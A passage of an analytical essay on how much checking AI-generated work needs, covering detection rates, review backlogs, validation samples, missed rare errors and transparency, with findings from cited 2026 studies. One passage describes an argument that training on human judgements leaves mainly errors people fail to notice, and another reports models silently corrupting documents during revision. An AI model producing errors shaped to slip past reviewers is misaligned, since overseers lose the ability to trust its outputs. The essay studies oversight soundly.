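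The formula also assumes that each check is a fresh attempt with the same chance of success. That is unrealistic when one person does all the checks, because whatever made them miss an error the first time usually still applies the second time. An analyst who doesn't know that Home Depot publishes comparable sales will accept "not disclosed" on every reading. In the extreme case, a reviewer always finds half of the errors and never finds the other half. The first check then has a detection rate of 50%, and a clean result lowers the residual error from 20% to 11.1%. Later checks don't lower it any further, but a reviewer who trusts the formula would believe it was 3% after three clean checks.

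In *Cheap AI Output Can Still Be Expensive Work. Here's How to Tell*, Myers (2026) makes a similar point from his experience as the founder of an AI implementation firm. He used to treat a second approval as proof of judgement, but now thinks it can leave a firm with only one judgement if the reviewer saw the case only through the machine's account. This is an opinion, not an experimental finding, though the logic is hard to fault. A second check adds more if it uses a different source, method or person.

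Some evidence suggests that AI output contains hard-to-see errors. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Of those who answered a question about subtly incorrect code, 40% said they now met it more often than before their colleagues began writing with AI, and 26% said less often. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the change had been merged. These are recollections, so they don't provide a detection rate for the formula.

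### Corrections that create new errors

Whether correcting an error brings the work closer to its end depends on how many new errors the correction creates. Suppose each correction creates m new errors on average. The Home Depot memo had 7 contradicted claims. Correcting them would create 7m new errors, correcting those would create 7m², and so on. If m is below 1, the total is 7/(1 − m) corrections, or about 9 when m is 0.2, 14 when it is 0.5, and 70 when it is 0.9. If m is 1, the average number of errors never falls. If m is 1.1, the 7 errors become about 18 after ten rounds.

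This assumes that the reviewer finds every error in every round. If the reviewer finds only a share d of them, each round multiplies the expected number of errors by 1 − d(1 − m). That factor is below 1 whenever m is below 1, so poor detection adds rounds but doesn't change whether the expected number of errors shrinks toward zero. With a detection rate of 50% and corrections that create no new errors, it takes 4 rounds to bring the expected number of errors in the memo from 7 to below 0.5. If each correction creates half an error on average, it takes 10 rounds.

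Reviewers also introduce errors into claims that were correct. If they do this to a constant average of *a* claims per round, the expected number of errors settles at *a*/(*d*(1 − *m*)) instead of falling to zero. In a memo with 36 checkable claims, wrongly changing 0.7% of them per round makes *a* about 0.25. If *d* and *m* are both 0.5, the expected number of errors then settles at about one, however many more rounds of review follow.

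*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) measures this kind of damage in language models that revise answers. It separates two rates that a single accuracy score hides. The harm rate is the share of correct answers that a revision makes wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that it makes right. If 95 of 100 answers are correct before revision, a harm rate of 2% breaks 1.9 of them, while a recovery rate of 30% fixes only 1.5 of the other five, so the revision makes the set slightly worse. To break even, the recovery rate has to be 19 times the harm rate when the initial accuracy is 95%, but only 1.5 times when it is 60%.

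Repeated revision can make answers worse. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models checked their own answers over several rounds. Answers they judged correct left the loop, and the rest went on for correction. With each round, the models flagged more of the wrong answers but also failed to recognise more of the right ones, which stayed in the loop and could be changed to wrong answers. Under all three verification strategies tested, which varied in strictness, the share of correct answers made wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers corrected. Part of the decline may be due to selection, since the correct answers a model easily recognises leave first.

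*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) suggests why revision does harm. On a task of predicting film ratings, models almost always made each other's predictions worse, even though those predictions were fairly good. They mostly improved people's predictions, which were weaker to begin with. According to the paper, this happens because a model moves any answer towards the one it would have given on its own, which helps if the original was worse and hurts if it was as good or better.

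These experiments involve short answers, whereas *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested edits to whole documents in 52 professional fields. Each model received an instruction and then its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per expense category and then merging the files in date order, so a perfect editor would end up with the original document. After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, three leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. When some of the models were tested over 100 edits, the damage grew more slowly but did not level off.

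For a reviewer, the pattern of damage matters as much as the amount. In most rounds the best models kept the document nearly intact, but in a few they lost 10 to 30 points or more of the similarity score in a single round. These large failures account for about 80% of the total damage. The best models also tended to corrupt content rather than delete it, and a changed figure is harder to notice than a missing paragraph. So an analyst who asks a model to fix one line can't assume that the other lines are unchanged, even if the model's last three revisions did no harm.

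In the first round trip, the three models lost 3% to 6% of the content, which would be one or two claims in a memo with 36 checkable claims. But this is not an estimate of m, because splitting and merging a ledger is a much bigger change than correcting a growth rate, and nobody in the simulation was repairing errors that a reviewer had found. An analyst who types the 0.8% into the table by hand creates few new errors, apart from any inconsistency with sentences that still rely on the old entry. The results also vary by field and are improving quickly with newer models. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models made the round trips without loss, while earnings statements were among the harder documents. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model that Laban and colleagues dated, scored 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%.

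Revision works much better when something outside the model tests the result. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated logic problems into programs that a solver could run, then revised the programs that failed. With revisions, average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 78.0%. Even so, some programs reached the revision limit without being approved, and some approved programs were wrong.

Much office writing has no test that shows when checking is finished. In Social Europe's *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, a writer of research grant applications says a proposal used to take three to five versions, but one written with an AI assistant this year took more than a hundred. The writer asked both the model and colleagues for criticism and had to decide who was right when they disagreed. The writer didn't measure the time spent, and the extra versions may have improved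 the proposal. But a human or AI critic can always suggest another change, so writers can't rely on the suggestions running out to tell them when to stop.

Software teams show little sign of endless correction in their reviews of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues check before they are merged. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found no difference in rounds at one company when they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored were also as likely as others to be merged eventually. If each correction typically created nearly one new error, and reviewers noticed,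 there should be far more rounds. But reviewers may have missed some of the new errors, as the typical reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled at this company.

### The review backlog

Reviewers can finish each review on time and still never run out of work, because more outputs are already waiting. If a week's new outputs need A hours of review and reviewers have C hours, the backlog grows by A − C hours in any week when A is greater than C.

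Even a small difference between the hours of checking that arrive and the hours reviewers have can decide whether a backlog grows or clears. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that three reviewers each have ten hours a week, and 40 outputs arrive weekly that each take an hour to check. The backlog grows by 10 hours a week. After 12 weeks it is 120 hours, and a new output waits four weeks. If the team then finds a way to check an output in half an hour, the backlog falls to 60 hours. New outputs now take only 20 of the 30 hours available each week, so the backlog clears in six weeks.

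Rework can create a backlog even when the team has time to check every output once. With 28 outputs a week, the same team has 2 hours to spare. But if 20% of all checks send the output back for correction and another full check, the 28 outputs need 35 checks, and the backlog grows by 5 hours a week.

He and colleagues studied a backlog of this kind at a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 they had roughly done so. The total number of pull requests was then 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

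Careful review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which tripled. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The number with such a comment still rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, so each reviewer was doing about as much careful review as before. The rest of the additional pull requests received an approval without comment, an automated review, or both. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

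Pull requests that received careful review also took longer to complete. He and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of time from first commit to completion for commented pull requests was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall completion times recovered sooner, but only because more pull requests bypassed careful review. The backlog could have grown without limit, but the standard of checking fell instead. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, so quality did not drop suddenly, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had a public target to meet, so most firms would probably see a smaller surge.

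The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues describe the same pressure. Since AI-assisted writing began, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 22% said it had become easier. Nearly half (47%) said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Using AI to review did not appear to solve the problem. Although 68% thought it had made their reviews faster, none of four measures of AI review was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty, probably because those with the longest queues had the most reason to try it.

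Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that this is not just a temporary shortage of staff. He treats a task as a series of E decisions. For a share ν of them, the AI agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also spends some effort per decision on verifying the results, correcting them and dividing up the task. The total is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E,

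where the three c terms are the average effort per decision for verification, correction and division. Twice the task means twice the human effort. A better agent lowers the terms in the brackets, but as long as any of them is above zero, effort remains proportional to E.

The verification term, c_v, can fall to almost nothing when software can test the output, as with code that has good tests or a formal mathematical proof. Liang argues that when only a person can judge the output, any meaningful check has to cover at least some fraction of it, so the amount to check grows with the output. In his example, a person checks a chain of steps whenever the chance that all recent steps are correct would otherwise drop below 80%. That means checking every 4 steps if each step is correct 95% of the time, and every 22 if each is correct 99% of the time. The more accurate agent needs far fewer checks,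 but doubling the length of the chain still doubles their number.

Liang calls the proportionality "essentially bookkeeping" because he assumes it in each term. His simulations reproduce it but don't test it against real work. He lists five assumptions and considers what would happen if each one failed. If one high-level instruction could settle many later decisions, effort would grow somewhat more slowly than the task. If agents could partly predict a person's wishes, the total would be lower but still proportional. Automated tests would remove most of the verification. If people discovered what they wanted only as the work went on, they would have to be more involved. And if an agent learned quickly enough during a task, the effort of specifying the task could grow only with the logarithm of its length. Liang thinks this last possibility is the most likely to prove him wrong, but he knows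 of no current system that achieves it.

Even if human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, checking a finite task takes finite effort. Checking becomes endless when a firm responds to a better tool by producing more. In Liang's simulation, each decision takes 0.84 units of human effort with a moderately capable agent and 0.36 with a much better one. A firm that switches to the better agent and triples its output therefore needs 28% more human effort.

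Mathematicians have had this problem with single, very long outputs. *We taught machines to generate answers*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026 with an argument of about 125 pages, and that nine mathematicians wrote a nineteen-page companion paper to explain it. The mathematician Terence Tao uses the term "proof indigestion" for when proofs arrive faster than the field can absorb them. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic used an AI model to find a counterexample to another old conjecture. The counterexample was 216 characters long, and people could check it by hand within a day. This shows that important results can be quick to check, so asking for the shortest checkable form of an answer may save more reviewing time than using a faster reviewer.

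Liang also claims that the experience people need to learn how far to trust an agent grows in proportion to the size of the task. This seems too pessimistic when a tool does the same job many times. Lijo's 4.5% threshold requires roughly 67 error-free briefs whether the firm goes on to produce a thousand briefs or a hundred thousand, as long as the firm keeps count and the tool stays the same.

### Starting from zero every time

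In the earlier example with a detection rate of 50%, suppose the tool has improved and now makes errors in only 2% of outputs. The first check is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 3.3%, so the firm should stop checking every output. But if nobody has recorded the results, reviewers may still assume an error rate of 20% and check each output three times. The checks and the few errors they miss take an average of 31 minutes per output, compared with an expected loss of 12 minutes if the firm accepts every output unread. For an analyst with 120 memos a year, the difference adds up to about 38 wasted hours.

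To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3.3%, the analyst needs about 90 memos in a row without an error. This holds only if the checks would have found any errors. If each memo gets one check with a detection rate of 10%, then 90 clean results rule out only error rates above about 33%. Errors that are hard to see therefore prolong checking in two ways. A clean check is weaker evidence that a memo is correct, and a run of clean checks is weaker justification for checking later memos less.

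A change of tool can also cut the record short. The analyst produces 30 memos a quarter and needs three quarters to reach 90. If the vendor replaces the model every six months and the analyst restarts the count each time, the count never gets past 60. Real changes can come faster. Developers at the company studied by He and colleagues had three new leading models within five months, between September 2025 and February 2026, and the usage records did not show which model a developer was using. With records like these, a reviewer who notices a fall in errors can't tell whether it is due to the current model.

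In the opinion piece *Adversarial Communication*, the blogger Glyph (2026) argues that users have to check every AI result that could have consequences, because where the tools make mistakes is uncertain and constantly changing. The premises don't fully support this conclusion. A user who can't predict which outputs are wrong may still know that few of them are, and some consequences are too minor to justify a check. Constant change is the more serious difficulty, because last month's error rate may no longer apply. Glyph's argument depends on how much a change of model usually alters the pattern of errors, which has to be measured.

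Newman and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether reviewers end up repeating themselves, and it is mixed. Some interviewees said that the same mistakes kept coming back because neither the people submitting code nor their AI agents learned from the comments. One had blocked a pull request and received a very similar one a month later. Another said that reviewers used to go easier on colleagues whose code usually worked, but now they can't tell how much of the code a colleague wrote, so they have to read every pull request as though an intern had written it. A colleague's track record was no longer a good guide because the colleague was no longer the one making the mistakes.

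In the survey, however, only 24% of respondents said they saw the same kinds of mistakes across pull requests more often than before AI, while 32% said less often. There was no clear change in how often they had to repeat their feedback. The researchers had chosen most of the interviewees for their heavy review loads, so the interviewees may have seen the problem at its worst. Some reviewers do see repeated mistakes, but the survey doesn't support the idea that they are becoming more common in general. For many reviewers, though, the lessons no longer reach a colleague, since 62% of respondents agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed.

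*AI Debt*, a conceptual article, borrows two remedies from how software teams manage shortcuts in their code. A debt register would record the debts a team takes on by using AI output before anyone has validated it. A definition-of-done rule would set in advance what must happen before the work counts as finished. Such a rule can end a review that would otherwise continue, but it can't make the checks better. Under a rule of three clean checks, a reviewer who finds half of the errors each time would approve outputs with a 3% chance of being wrong, and one who finds a tenth of them would approve outputs with a 15% chance.

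## Does a more reliable tool need less checking?

A firm can spend less time on review after switching to a tool that makes fewer errors, but only under two conditions. The firm must know the new error rate, and its reviewers must find rare errors as easily as common ones, and it isn't safe to assume either.

### The price of catching one error

With an error rate of p and a detection rate of d, a share pd of checks catch an error. If each check takes c minutes, catching one error takes c/(pd) minutes on average. The table uses invented numbers for a 10-minute check that finds half of the errors.

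| Error rate | Checks per error caught | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 40 | 400 |
| 1% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 20,000 |

If an escaped error wastes 600 minutes, it makes sense to spend 100 or even 400 minutes catching one, but not 2,000. The checking time per error caught reaches 600 minutes at an error rate of 3.3%, which is the break-even rate for this check.

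Checking the investment memos is worthwhile at the current error rate. A full check takes 108 minutes and 37% of Codex's memos contain a contradicted claim, so finding one faulty memo takes about five hours on average if the check misses nothing. If a later version made such errors in only 2% of memos, finding a faulty one would take 90 hours.

Two tools with almost the same accuracy can need quite different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. The second system probably needed less review because its doubtful outputs were easier to pick out.

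### Three hundred clean outputs

Before the firm can save time on review, it has to establish that errors are rare. The earlier estimates of how many clean outputs this takes used a rule of thumb that assumes the firm draws outputs at random and its checks catch every error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the p that makes this chance 5%. This bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A clean sample of 300 therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

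At 10 minutes each, those 300 checks take 50 hours, while checking all 10,000 outputs would take 1,667 hours. The unread outputs could still contain almost 100 errors if the error rate is just under 1%. But that rate is well below the break-even rate of 3.3%, so the firm should leave those outputs unread.

Higher stakes require a larger sample. The firm needs a bound below c/(dL), where L is the loss from an escaped error, so it needs about 3dL/c clean outputs. This is again 90 outputs when L is 600 minutes, and it rises to 900 when L is 6,000 minutes. When L is 60,000 minutes, the firm has to check 9,000 of its 10,000 outputs before it can stop, which saves little checking. One-off validation works best when there are many outputs and no single error would cause a disastrous loss.

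A good tool can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 300 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. One error raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%. A firm that expects the occasional error could plan for a sample of about 475, which can contain one error and still support a claim that the error rate is under 1%.

### How a clean sample can mislead

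A new model makes the sample out of date, just as it restarted the analyst's count of clean memos. Repeating the validation may still take less time than checking every output. The software company that He and colleagues studied had three new models in five months. At that rate, if the 10,000 outputs arrived within five months, repeating the validation would take 150 hours, compared with 1,667 hours to check them all. However, the firm has to know that the model has changed.

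A change in the inputs can have the same effect even if the tool stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool makes errors only in memos on companies that have just changed how they report sales, and gets 20% of those memos wrong. If such companies make up 1% of the inputs, the overall error rate is 0.2%, and a sample of 300 memos has a 55% chance of containing no errors. If new accounting rules then raise their share to 20%, the error rate rises to 4%, four times the 1% upper bound that an error-free sample seemed to support.

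Evidence from social science suggests that automated analysis is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested a workflow that stops AI-assisted research at human checkpoints. The workflow improved reliability most on a historical dataset that has unusual conventions and appears little in the published literature, and less on well-known health datasets. The paper did not directly measure how far each dataset was from the model's training data, so familiarity is a plausible but unproven explanation. A firm that validates a tool on its standard cases should still expect it to be less reliable on unusual ones.

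A sample can also miss rare but severe errors. If one output in 1,000 contains an error that wastes 60,000 minutes, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no such errors. The expected loss is still 60 minutes per output, and a 10-minute check that finds half of these errors would prevent an average of 30 minutes of loss per output. A firm that relied on such a sample would therefore stop checking when it should continue.

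The fourth problem is that the people who check the sample may miss errors. If they find only a share d of the errors, a clean sample of n outputs supports an upper bound on the error rate of about 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. With the routine check, which finds half of the errors, 300 clean results support only the claim that the error rate is under 2%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 600 clean outputs and 100 hours, still a small fraction of the time needed to check everything. But the firm can make this correction only if it knows d.

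*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that d may be especially low for AI systems trained on human judgements. If people correct the errors they notice during training, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. The paper is about AI-generated safety research and doesn't measure a detection rate. If its argument is right, training can make a tool look more reliable than it is, because it removes the errors that a validation sample would have exposed.

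### Following a poor aid, ignoring a good one

A firm can calculate how much checking a tool needs, but its staff may not adjust their checking to match. Human-factors researchers have studied this with automated aids that diagnose a situation or raise an alarm, such as cockpit traffic alerts. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports, from earlier experiments and reviews, that when an aid is more reliable than its user, the user does better with it than alone, but worse than if they simply followed it. People depend on an aid less as it gets less reliable, but some still rely on it when its reliability falls below about 75%, even though they would do better to ignore it. The paper cites a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon and an earlier study by Maltz and Shinar for this last point.

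An aid below the 75% threshold can be worse than none, because people can ignore bad advice only if they recognise it as bad. That figure comes from people who had to decide quickly, often while doing another task. It doesn't set a minimum for tools that draft memos, where a wrong draft may still save typing and an analyst can look things up. We don't know how far the threshold would move if people had more time.

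*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found something similar with a current AI model. It looked at 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, the kind a firm would send to people for review. The model got 76 of them (62%) wrong. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers before giving their own. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. So they distinguished good suggestions from bad ones only slightly, and they usually followed a model that was wrong on most of these questions.

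People can also make too little use of a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that gave its own answer and an estimate of its certainty. The aid would be right about 93% of the time if it erred equally in both directions, but people using it performed close to the worst of the comparison models. They also combined their own judgements with the aid's less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. In an office, a reviewer who underused a good tool in this way would spend time second-guessing correct outputs and would make some of them worse.

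In these experiments, how much people relied on the tool was only loosely related to how reliable it was. A better tool may therefore save no review time until someone measures its error rate and changes the instructions.

### Why people miss rare errors

Even a reviewer who checks every output may miss a larger share of the errors when errors are rarer. The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

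Wolfe's group then ran an experiment with luggage, described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers looked for guns and knives, with the same 20 threats hidden among either 40 bags or 1,000. They missed about 20% of the threats in the small set and 40% in the large one.

Volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal workflow of a hospital's breast screening service. Half showed a cancer, but they added them so gradually that cancers still appeared in only about 1% of all cases. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, who between them missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three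 hours and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

The two conditions differed in rarity, but the radiologists also knew that the second was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that people should be more motivated when they think they are reading real patients' scans, which would make them miss fewer cancers in the clinic. That seems right, though a three-hour study session with nothing else to do may also help them concentrate.

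In the signal detection model that Woods used, reviewers can miss more errors because they become worse at recognizing them or because their threshold for reporting one rises. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by a large amount (1.8 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably.

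A reviewer of a very good tool may notice something odd and let it pass because the tool is usually right. The benefit is that a higher threshold for flagging a problem generally means fewer false alarms. In the hospital study, false alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

The shift was larger in experiments that told people after each item whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that an item was clean, which teaches people to expect more clean items. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect in real work. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had usable data. The effect could be weaker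 in an office, where an analyst who approves memos seldom learns within minutes whether each one was sound. But radiologists also rarely get immediate feedback, and they were still more likely to miss cancers when cancers were rare.

Lapses of attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and tracked how often their minds wandered. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. A reviewer whose mind wanders needs a different remedy from one who sees the problem and dismisses it. Habit may add to both problems. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get used to responding "nothing here" and do so too quickly. An "approve" button could easily encourage the same habit.

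*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people also monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. This *complacency* is most likely after the automation has worked well for a long time. It depends on having other tasks, as most analysts do, whereas the rarity effect appears even when searching is a person's only task. Feigh, in the article that the Kansas Press Association carried, adds that people may gradually become less vigilant when their checks keep finding nothing.

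How much of the work a person hands over also matters. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action. More automation went with better performance in routine conditions (average rank correlation 0.51) and worse performance when the automation failed and the person had to take over (−0.34). The trade-off was steeper in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action (0.68 and −0.90, though the second figure rests on only a few experiments). On this evidence, an analyst who gets a table of figures should cope better with a failure than one who gets a finished verdict. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones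 in kind.

There is less evidence on people who check the work of language models. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. The experiment compared kinds of failure rather than rare and common failures, so it doesn't replicate the rarity effect. It suggests that reviewers of a language model would miss many errors even at a high error rate. A programmer may have to run the right test before a defect becomes visible, whereas the target in a visual search is already on the screen.

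Researchers have found it difficult to improve the detection of rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known test cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each scan. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattered test cases with feedback did reduce misses in a simple letter search. But the benefit was greatest for targets that matched the test cases, so this method may help less when reviewers can't predict what the next error will look like.

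Test cases are still useful for measuring detection, and Evans and colleagues suggest a routine version of their method for auditing radiologists. It would supply the detection rate, d, that the validation sample needs, provided that the planted errors are rare. They need to be rare because a good tool's validation sample is mostly clean, so its reviewers are looking for rare errors too. If the hospital had relied on the session in which half of the cases showed cancer, it would have estimated d at 88%, when it was 70% in the clinic. A clean sample of 300 would then have seemed to support an upper bound of 1.1% on the error rate instead of 1.4%.

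### When fewer errors still escape

A more reliable tool makes fewer errors, but reviewers may miss a larger share of them. The share of outputs with a missed error is the error rate times the miss rate, so it falls as long as the error rate drops by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. The search experiments allow a rough test of which effect is stronger.

| Experiment | Miss rate, common targets | Miss rate, rare targets | Missed per 1,000 images, common | Missed per 1,000 images, rare |
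|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% (in 50% of images) | 30% (in 1%) | 35 | 3 |
| Luggage search in Scientific American | 20% (in 50%) | 40% (in 2%) | 100 | 8 |
| Evans and colleagues | 12% (in 50%) | 30% (in about 1%) | 60 | 3 |

In all three, the total falls by more than 90%, because targets became 25 to 50 times rarer while the miss rate only doubled or roughly quadrupled. But few tools improve that much in one step, and the balance could be different for a smaller improvement.

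A closer result comes from a game in which players search for illegal items. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of its trials in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, as Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports. At the 92% detection rate, an item that appeared exactly 1% of the time would be missed 0.8 times in 1,000 trials. At the 27% rate, an item that appeared exactly 0.15% of the time would be missed 1.1 times, even though it appeared less than a sixth as often. These are extreme cases within each group, and the rare items may have been harder to see, but the figures show that the total number of misses doesn't have to fall as items become rarer.

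The harm from a rising miss rate is limited because the rate can't exceed 100%. If reviewers used to miss half of the errors, halving the tool's error rate ensures that no more escape than before, even if reviewers stop finding any. The risk is greatest where review was good and the tool improves only a little. Suppose careful reviewers miss 10% of errors from a tool that is wrong 4% of the time, so that 4 errors escape per 1,000 outputs. If a new version is wrong 3% of the time and the reviewers relax and miss 20%, 6 errors escape. To rule out an increase however much they relax, the tool's error rate would have to be 0.4% or lower.

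*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are very costly, goes further and argues that verification can become more expensive as accuracy improves, because people miss rare errors. The cost per error caught does rise, but the cost per output rises only if the firm insists on catching the same share of errors as before. If a reader misses 30% of errors, as in the clinic, getting back below the laboratory's 12% would take a second independent reading, which would cut the miss rate to 9% but double the work. For cancer, that may well be justified. For a memo with a 1% chance of an error that would waste 600 minutes, the first reading would save an average of about 4 minutes and the second about 1, so if each reading takes 10 minutes, the firm should do neither.

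The paper is more convincing about volume. In its example, AI helps companies submit three times as many applications to a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. At that volume, a tool's error rate has to fall to less than a third of its earlier level to keep more errors from getting past review. If reviewers also miss twice as large a share of the errors, it has to fall to less than a sixth.

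## Does a more transparent tool make checking cheaper?

A firm that can't lower its tool's error rate may still be able to make the errors easier to find by making the tool more transparent. Transparency can refer to at least four different features. In the Home Depot memo, the tool could explain why it reached a "constructive" view, link each figure to the supporting line of the earnings release, attach a confidence score to each figure, or deliver some results in a form that another program can verify, such as a total together with its parts.

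A feature helps if it makes checking take less work or helps reviewers catch more errors. It does harm if it only makes reviewers trust the output more, because they then check less whether or not the tool is reliable. Links and machine verification do best by this standard. Explanations help in some experiments and only build trust in others. A confidence score doesn't change the work each check takes, but it can reduce the number of checks if low-scoring outputs are more likely to be wrong.

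### Explanations that are quick to check

*Overreliance* means accepting an automated output that is wrong. By the early 2020s, many experiments had found that explanations did not reduce it, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected a simpler cause: in those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to bother.

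They tested this with mazes, which can be easy or hard and need no special knowledge. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, that path went through a wall. Participants weren't told how accurate the AI was and got no feedback during the test itself.

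Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10). The path made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance on the hardest mazes (50 by 50). This fits the idea that people compare the effort of each option. Solving a small maze takes about as long as following a highlighted path, but solving a large one takes much longer.

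The format of the explanation also mattered. Another 170 people received the same path in written directions ("left, up, right"), and they accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who had no explanation. Matching the words to the maze was apparently too much work. In a separate experiment with 114 people, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. The participants were weighing the effort of checking against the loss from an error, as a firm should. Vasconcelos and colleagues report these effects as coefficients from a statistical model, which are better evidence of the effects' direction than of their size.

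Another version made the mistakes obvious by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But a program that can detect an illegal path could avoid suggesting it. Even the ordinary highlighted path was unusually helpful, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A language model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that has no obvious flaw.

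### When an explanation settles the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. It compares a good explanation to a *certificate* in computer science, which is a proposed solution that is quick to check even though it may be very slow to find. One example is a colouring of a network's points with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring may take exponential time, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once.

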